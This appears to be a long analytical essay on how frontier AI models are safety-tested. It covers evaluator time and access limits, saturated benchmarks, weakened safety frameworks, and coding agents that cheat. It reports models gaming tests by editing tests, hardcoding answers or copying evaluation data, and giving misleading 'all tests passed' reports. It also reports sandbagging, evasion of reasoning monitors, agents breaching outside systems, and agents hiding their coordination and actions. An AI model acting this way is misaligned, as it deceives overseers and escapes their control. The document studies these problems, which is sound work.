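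Apollo also ran a version in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. It saw no false labels in 20,000 runs of this version, which puts the rate below 0.015 percent. Apollo could run all these tests in three days because it had high-throughput access for two of them.

A cap on usage can therefore limit testing as much as a shorter window does. If a tester has time for 3,000 runs but must share the connection equally with three others, the tester can complete only 750. If none of those runs fails, the result supports a failure rate below 0.4 percent instead of below 0.1 percent.

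Some incidents are so rare that an ordinary evaluation will probably miss them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had reached the real systems of outside organizations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. At that rate, an evaluator with 3,000 runs would have a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment that had live internet access, so the rate depends on the setup as well as on the models.

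The 3/n rule has the same limitation, since it covers only the situation that the testers ran. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. An evaluator who tried only the second wording could have run it thousands of times without learning about the 12 percent rate under the first.

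### What more runs cannot buy

Testers need time to think of the right situation to test, build it and check that it works, and extra computing power can only partly replace that time. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo decided to give no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

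Apollo declined to run its existing tests and report a score, which made it clear that the evidence was missing. Readers might have taken a low score as a sign that the model was safe. The decision did not stop the release, because the release did not depend on Apollo's assessment.

Apollo reported results for Astra but warned against relying on them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Given this and the limited testing time, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Running the same tests many more times would not have changed that, because Apollo would have needed tests that the model was less likely to recognize.

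AISI also ran short of time when testing whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning and actions. It completed four tests of related abilities, such as controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and found large increases. But it did not complete the tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools. AISI could therefore conclude that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but could not determine whether Astra could do so in practice.

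METR faced a different obstacle when it tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Repeating the tasks would mostly have produced more cheating, so METR would have had to repair or replace the tasks. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in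 AI capabilities.

Testers also need time to find out the most a model can do. A low score may mean only that they gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason. Hard tasks can also take the model a long time. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, it took 29 hours to succeed. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. These 41 hours would take up more than half of a three-day window. Evaluators can save time by having a model attack several browsers at once, but they still have to find a setup mistake before they can correct it.

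Trials with people are slower still. To learn whether a model would help a novice do dangerous laboratory work, researchers must watch people attempt similar but safe work with and without the model. OpenAI has run such studies on earlier models. For Astra, it relied mainly on written tests, external testing and those earlier studies, and treated the model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

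A developer that doesn't have time to wait for test results can sensibly put safeguards in place as if the results had been bad. This works less well when the developer has no adequate safeguards against a danger, because then the only cautious choice is to delay the release.

### Who decides what evaluators can see

A long testing period is of limited use if evaluators lack the access they need. To measure dangerous capabilities, for example, they often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, helps them look for deception.

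OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some evaluators both kinds of access. METR got both with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo did not have access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. AISI found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries it relied on were missing from Astra's longest simulated cyberattacks.

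Evaluators also accept limits on what they can publish. OpenAI requires them to sign nondisclosure agreements and reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay them whatever the result, though some decline. METR declines payment for this work but accepts free use of the models.

OpenAI reviewed METR's report on Sol, and METR said the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so a reader who sees only favorable reports can't tell whether an unfavorable one exists. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

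Developers can also refuse access altogether. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

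There is no direct evidence that Anthropic was punishing an evaluator for bad news. Other possible explanations are that the company had paused some external cyber evaluations to tighten their security, and that Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected organizations in the United States. The restricted release is at most a partial explanation, because Mythos 5 had a similar restriction when AISI tested it. The British government says AISI continues to work closely with Anthropic.

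### Whether release is the right moment to test

Some evaluators think the weeks before release are the wrong time to focus on. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with harmful goals would already do damage during training or internal testing, according to Axios. A longer testing period before launch would not prevent that damage.

Events in 2026 support the argument. In July, during OpenAI's safety tests, hundreds of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board and worked to conceal what they had done. The three incidents that Anthropic found and Mythos 5's attempt to plant code also happened during testing.

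After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added a requirement that Astra pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. Even then, OpenAI restricted its use for an initial period. It also paused internal work that did not meet its new security and monitoring rules until the teams involved fixed the problem.

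Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed. If a later model misbehaves less, it may be safer, or it may have learned during training to avoid getting caught. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR has begun assessing developers periodically, alongside its tests of individual models.

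But Hobbhahn's argument applies mainly to harm that a model causes on its own initiative. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack usually can't use the model until its release, and the safeguards against such misuse may not be finished until shortly before then. In six hours of expert testing, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that external red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If testers find a serious flaw, they need enough time to test the fix too.

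A staged release can provide some of that time. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a preview for a small group of trusted partners, with general release planned for the following weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It did so at the US government's request. During such a preview, outsiders can keep testing while few people have access, but the developer has already announced the product and may find it harder to delay or cancel the general release.

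Developers need to test models both before internal use and before release. Moving some tests earlier would keep them out of the final rush, but testers would still be under pressure because the developer's own researchers want to use the new model as soon as possible, especially if it speeds up their work on the next one. Tests on an early checkpoint may also miss problems that later training introduces, so developers have to repeat at least some of them on the finished model.

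## AI safety tests that stop measuring, and thresholds that are rewritten

Many dangerous-capability evaluations are now too easy for the models they test, and some models can also recognize a test or cheat on it. When a test stops measuring anything for these reasons, giving the evaluator more time doesn't help. The developer has to judge the danger some other way, and sometimes it rewrites the rule that the test was meant to enforce.

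### What a low score can prove

A developer can't let a model help build a real biological weapon to see whether it could, so testers give it easier tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should manage. If the model does badly on those, it presumably lacks the harder capability too, and the developer can rule the danger out. A high score is much weaker evidence, because the model may be dangerous or may just be good at short, tidy tasks.

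Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would score above the rule-out threshold 98 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of harmless models score that high, a low score cuts the developer's estimate to about 0.2 percent, and a high score raises it to 69 percent. A few generations later, 90 percent of harmless models score above the threshold. The test is then saturated, and a high score raises the estimate only from 10 to 11 percent.

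In principle, saturation is a fairly safe way for a test to fail, because the developer can still act as if the danger were real. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Saturation becomes a problem when a developer responds to a high score by looking for another reason to rule the danger out.

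### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the ability to take over the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. Anthropic tested for this with a set of automated research tasks, each with a threshold score for ruling the ability out.

The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had roughly reached those scores in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) stressed that the model had only just reached them and cited, as supporting evidence, a survey of 18 employees who used it heavily. None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the scores, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) based the rule-out primarily on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

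All 16 said that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon. But some thought it already could with good enough scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. An experimental scaffold gave this view some support by more than doubling the model's performance on one of the automated tests.

Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen people at random, their unanimous "no" would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues saying "yes." METR (2026) reviewed the argument as it appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people tend to give badly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

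METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion, that the risk was very low, on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because, since the release, its own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but no company can use it to decide whether to release a model, because it arrives after the release. METR published its review in May, three months after the launch. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the risk report did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

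Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had less room left to measure improvement. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. It got credit for a puzzle if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts, so the score does not show that Opus 4.6 was reliable. Counting any success is still a sensible way to measure danger, since a real attacker can often try again.

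On another test, CyberGym, the model scored 66 percent with one attempt per task. Anthropic still considered all its cyber tests saturated and said they could no longer track progress. Its testers had also seen abilities that the tests did not capture. None of this affected a gate, because the policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity.

Trials with people are slow, but they may stay useful after automated tests saturate. In biology, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on a range of tasks, but it was slightly less helpful to experts in a trial, and the experts' plans still contained errors that would make them fail. Anthropic still considered the rule-out less clear than it would like, since it had only a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and what help they would need, partly because of restrictions on access to information.

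### What developers use instead

Anthropic had planned for the problem with its research tests. When it released Opus 4.5, it said it no longer expected these tests to be "load-bearing." It said it would write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which its policy required once a model crossed the automation threshold. In these reports, the company argues that the model, however capable, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals.

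This looks more like retirement than erosion, because Anthropic recorded the decision, gave a reason and replaced the old test. But it meets only part of the criterion, because the chief executive, who answers for the company's releases, made the final decision on capability thresholds with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also published the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 five days after the launch, so outsiders could not examine it beforehand. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted version and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly.

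OpenAI has handled most of its unclear cases by assuming that the model is dangerous, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI did not make this assumption for AI self-improvement, where it concluded that none of the three reached "High," and that conclusion still depends on tests that can give a low score.

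Anthropic has moved toward estimating how much faster its own AI research is going. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in one for a Haiku model. These figures are closer to the actual concern than a score on a coding task, but they mostly reflect models that employees have already been using, so they are weak evidence of what the next model will do.

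External evaluators have the same shortage of hard tests. The Decoder reports that METR uses 228 tasks to measure how long a task a model can complete, and that only five would take a person 16 hours or more. One extra success among those five changes the score at that length by 20 percentage points. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure and does not give precise estimates above 16 hours. Longer tasks would help, but a task that takes a person several weeks is expensive to write and check, and models may have advanced by the time it is ready.

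### Tests that the model recognizes

Once a test is saturated, high scores are uninformative and only low scores can rule out a risk. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can make low scores uninformative too. The model may act better than usual on a test of its behavior, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

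How much a test understates misbehavior depends on how often the model recognizes the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2 percent of test runs, but never when it knows it is being tested. If it recognizes half of the runs as tests, it will misbehave in 0.4 percent of cases in real use. If it recognizes 99 percent of them, the rate in real use will be 20 percent. Testers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, as Apollo did for Astra, but the model may also notice without mentioning it.

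Anthropic has tried to get around this by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. Its researchers did this with Opus 4.6 and then repeated several evaluations, including tests of deception and of biology knowledge. They also tried to estimate how much awareness the model did not put into words. If a model behaves worse after such a change, some of its good behavior probably depended on recognizing the test. If its behavior stays the same, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers suppressed the right activity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

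### Tests that the model cheats on

Cheating can make the same result look too low or too high. METR produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs: about 11, 71 and more than 270 hours. The estimates differed only in how METR counted the cheating.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which produced the 11-hour estimate, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. This is fair when comparing models, since a model shouldn't get credit for copying the answer. But in a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, it risks understating what the model can do, which is the more dangerous error, because a model that copied the answer might also have been able to work it out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, by that count, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only this lowest estimate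 could easily have concluded that there was nothing new to worry about.

Counting attempts with cheating as successes avoided that mistake but pushed the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding those attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which were the most informative. Some of the cheating also took skill. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

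METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats, so the problem was partly in the test. Without a robust measurement, METR had to rely partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, so its evaluation was less independent than it would have been with a working test.

### Changes to the frameworks

A developer can also change what it has promised to do about the results. The table shows four changes that weakened an earlier rule, though the frameworks have become stricter in other places.

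| Framework | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning | Test the most powerful models "regularly" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test fine-tuned versions of a model | Test them only if the model's weights will be public |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No allowance for what competitors do | May adjust requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
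| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training or delay release if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay development if the company leads the race and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe |

Anthropic's change drew the most attention. The company had promised to pause in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. In version 3 it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also said that tests had given fewer clear answers than it had hoped. It promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

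Anthropic was right about the tests, as Opus 4.6 had just shown. A rule to stop at a threshold doesn't work if nobody can tell whether the model has reached it. But uncertainty about the tests doesn't by itself favor a weaker rule. The company could have treated every unclear result as a crossing, as it had with Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. The argument about competitors is the deciding reason to continue, and competition is also one of the main sources of delivery pressure.

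OpenAI's clause about competitors makes the same pressure part of the rule. OpenAI reasons that a dangerous model from another developer changes the risks, so holding back its own model may protect fewer people. It promised that before lowering a requirement it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. That last promise should stop two developers with the same clause from taking turns lowering their standards, but the clause still lets the least careful company influence how careful the others have to be.

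OpenAI was less open about the change to fine-tuning tests, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out was missing from its list of changes. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had been running these tests only on older models, the company first stopped following the rule for its newest models and then removed most of it, much as NASA's engineers widened the accepted limits after each damaged seal.

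Google DeepMind's change from testing every three months to testing "regularly" means that outsiders can't tell whether a test is late. The change is easy to overlook because the new wording sounds no weaker. In September 2025, the company also made its framework stricter by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks and extending its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

Companies can also change a rule just before it would apply to them. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered threats from some sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticized Anthropic for quietly weakening the requirement.

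Most of these changes are well documented but lack independent approval, so they only partly meet the criterion for telling retirement from erosion. The companies published the new texts and usually gave reasons, whereas NASA's upper management received less information about the booster waivers. But the people who approve a framework are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, which is a weaker check than a veto.

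Openly amending a threshold is still better than reinterpreting it without announcement. *My reading of Anthropic's ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted* argues that Anthropic once treated a binding threshold for a model's autonomy as only an early warning. The post has a later correction, so the charge may not fully hold, but it sensibly recommends that the company officially raise a threshold that is too low.

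### Missing documents and missed procedures

Outsiders can't judge whether a developer followed its framework until the developer publishes its test results. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

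Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and had not published a model card because the release was experimental, so the missing card doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test. But people could use the model despite the label. If a company can postpone a safety document by calling a release "experimental," it has a reason to use the label more often when it is in a hurry.

Anthropic has reported several lapses of its own. In October 2024, it said it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that in others it might have missed basic ways of getting the best performance out of the model. It considered the added risk minimal. The delay probably didn't matter much, but the second lapse could have, because a dangerous model can look harmless if the tests don't bring out its full abilities.

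In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious problem, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) it uses against chemical and biological misuse. It had not noticed the gap at the time, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic revised its earlier risk assessment upward but still rated the risk "low." This is a plain case of erosion, since the coverage lapsed without anyone deciding it was unnecessary.

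In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the disclosures moderately reassuring because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit them all. That seems fair. A developer that looks for its own mistakes and publishes them will appear more careless than one that does neither, so counting admitted mistakes is a poor way to compare companies.

### The August report and the factor of two

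By the time of that report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, and the company had changed the threshold they were supposed to check. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, a model no longer has to replace a junior researcher to meet the threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold now requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

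This revision improved the rule in at least one way. METR had criticized the February report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and the new threshold is meant to catch that speedup. The revision also gave Anthropic a number to measure.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

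In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had spent August to October examining internal data and interviewing staff, though it did not try the unreleased models. Most of the METR staff involved judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. This is again the judgment of a small group, but they had much better data than the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey and did not work for the company.

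The range is too wide to tell whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03. That difference hardly matters for safety, but how a developer responds to the uncertainty does. In a rule-out test, the developer should act as if the threshold has been crossed unless it can show otherwise, and an estimate of 1.97 with this much uncertainty doesn't show that. Anthropic gave itself the benefit of the doubt when it told the public that the figure was below two.

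Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep information from helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, though the redactions also protect trade secrets. Anthropic had made no redactions to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an October review of another part of the August report, but those reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report.

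Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a securities filing the same week, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, about three months after the August report, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. At twice the old pace, three months is enough for progress that used to take six.

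## AI agents that write, repair and alter tests

Programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, AI models that edit files, run the tests and try again until the task looks finished. An agent may write the code, write the tests for it, and repair whichever fails. Companies often train these models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, so a model can learn to make the tests pass by any method that works. Researchers call it reward hacking when that method exploits a flaw in the grading.

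A deadline pushes programmers to skip tests, and that pressure eases once the deadline has passed. Training an agent to pass tests creates similar pressure on every task, even when the project has no deadline. A deadline still matters because it leaves people less time to read what the agent changed.

### Tests in agents' pull requests

The public records of open-source projects, which keep every pull request (a proposed code change), mostly don't show agents simply removing tests that block them. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 pull requests made with an agent's help and 3,122 made by people, all from fairly popular projects. Of the pull requests made with an agent's help, 42.9 percent included tests, compared with 40.0 percent of those made by people.

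In a hand-checked sample of pull requests that touched tests, 68 percent of those from AI agents added new tests alongside a change to the product's code, compared with 55 percent of those from people. People more often modified existing tests alongside such changes (44 percent against 21 percent) or deleted them (5 percent against 1 percent).

Pooling projects like this can mislead, because agents do more of their work in projects that test less. Suppose that in one project people include tests 80 percent of the time and agents 85 percent, and in another the rates are 30 and 40 percent. If people do 90 percent of their work in the first project and agents do 90 percent of theirs in the second, the pooled rates are 75 percent for people and 44.5 percent for agents, even though agents include tests more often in both projects.

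The same research group corrected for this in October. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covered 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and compared agents with people inside each project. When all the projects were pooled, the shares of pull requests that changed tests were again nearly equal, at 60.1 percent for agents and 59.4 percent for people. But in a typical project, among changes of the same size, 55 percent of agents' pull requests changed tests, compared with 46 percent of people's. Agents again added tests more often than people did, and modified or deleted them less often.

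Fewer test deletions are not clearly a good sign, since Bhatta and colleagues found that developers mostly delete obsolete tests. An outdated test that still passes is a bigger problem. Suppose a team lowers an infusion pump's maximum rate from 10 to 8, and the old test only checks that the pump refuses a rate of 12. The test still passes, but it would not catch a pump that allows 9. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed, because the agents react to failures.

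In the October study, Milanese and colleagues also looked for tests that had lost all their checks, the most obvious way to weaken a test without deleting it. This happened to 0.79 percent of the tests that agents modified and 0.49 percent of those that people modified. The losses clustered in a few projects. Agents were clearly worse than people in seven of them, but the estimated rate for a typical project was lower for agents. Some of the checks may have moved to another part of the test code. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether agents weaken tests more often than people, which seems right. They also studied only merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the agents' worst attempts.

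A project can have tests that don't run the code an agent changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which agents had changed a product's code, and found that 49.6 percent also changed tests. Among the merged pull requests that could be built and run, the project's existing tests covered 61.5 percent of the lines agents changed in Java and 27.0 percent in Python. In 65 percent of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

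Some of this gap is normal, because existing tests often can't cover a new feature. The study has no human pull requests for comparison. The agents' own tests should have closed the gap, but they raised coverage in only 36 percent of the Java pull requests that included tests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones. In Java, the existing tests often already ran every changed line, so new tests couldn't raise coverage. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added new tests that missed the agent's own changes, so a manager who counts tests would see progress even though coverage hadn't improved.

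Error handling was one of the areas with the weakest test coverage. Of the lines that agents added to error-handling blocks in Python, 81 percent were not run by any test. In an infusion pump, such code might handle a sensor failure.

Agents have started to include tests more often. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that the share of agents' pull requests that touched a test file rose from 31 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent in July. Part of the rise came from a change in which agents people used. All of the January pull requests came from Devin, whose rate hardly moved, while most of July's came from OpenAI's Codex. But Codex's own rate also rose, from 31 percent in May to 58 percent in July.

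### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It is hard to tell from a merged pull request whether an agent solved the problem or only satisfied the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the specification, the description of what the code should do. For example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input must return 3 to pass. A solution that follows the specification will fail the changed tests, so any agent that passes them has cheated.

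When one wrong expected value in the tests made a task impossible, agents could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the realistic, multi-file tasks of this kind and 2.9 percent of the short, single-file ones, although the instructions told agents to stop and explain if a test was faulty. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models that edited them. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

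On short tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose instruction and 1 percent under the strictest one. On realistic tasks, the strict instruction only lowered its cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent. Letting GPT-5 flag the task for a human then cut the rate to 9 percent, but this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models, with 20 small Python tasks and 120 runs per model. They added Kimi and Gemini after the planned experiment.

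| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Cheating runs in which its report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In 97 percent of the cheating runs, the agent noted the contradiction while reasoning. Yet in many of the final reports it stated only that all tests passed, which was true but would have misled anyone who relied on it. Kimi cheated as often as Qwen but usually told the user what it had done and why, so a reviewer could have caught the cheating.

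Much of this cheating came from an ambiguous instruction. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. But a team can't foresee every conflict between its tests and its specification, so how a model behaves without that instruction still matters.

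Asking a model how it would behave is also not enough to establish whether it will cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about work, but it cheated in 86 percent of the coding runs.

The evidence that pressure makes agents cheat is weaker. Ozer and Nti told some agents that they had failed repeatedly and been criticized for it, and threatened others with shutdown, though neither kind of pressure is much like a release date. Taken together, the two seemed to raise cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. In an unplanned analysis of the three models that had cheated in the planned experiment, repeated failure raised cheating from 68 to 86 percent, while the threat of shutdown made no difference.

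*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary work, in which users pressed coding agents to improve a visible score. GPT models exploited the evaluation in 61.0 percent of runs and Claude models in 27.3 percent, most often by copying answers from the evaluation data. The first exploit typically came in round 7 for the GPT models and round 10 for the Claude models, so the agents usually tried other things first. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) likewise found that more models tended to try to cheat on tasks at the limit of what models could solve.

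These rates come from experiments designed to tempt the models, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat at work. Transformer reports that on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to in about 0.25 percent of cases. That is far below the experimental rates, but it is not negligible for a company that runs many agents.

Newer models seem to be improving. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models were given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra often recognizes when it is being tested, so its score may be better than its behavior in real use. UK AISI found no clear relationship between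 capability and attempted cheating on one of its evaluations, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters a good deal.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies also run teams of agents that build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one agent in a team cheats. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems under a rule against cheating and could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labeled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test, and "rejected" if it didn't.

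The main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing one, but the effect was weaker for some. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17 to 58 percent after one accepted cheat.

This looks something like normalization of deviance. Imitating working code may explain part of it, since every correct solution failed the faulty test and a teammate's cheat showed the agents how to pass. But imitation alone would not explain why adding a single line about an audit reversing the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Some agents also cheated without an example. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated,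 compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

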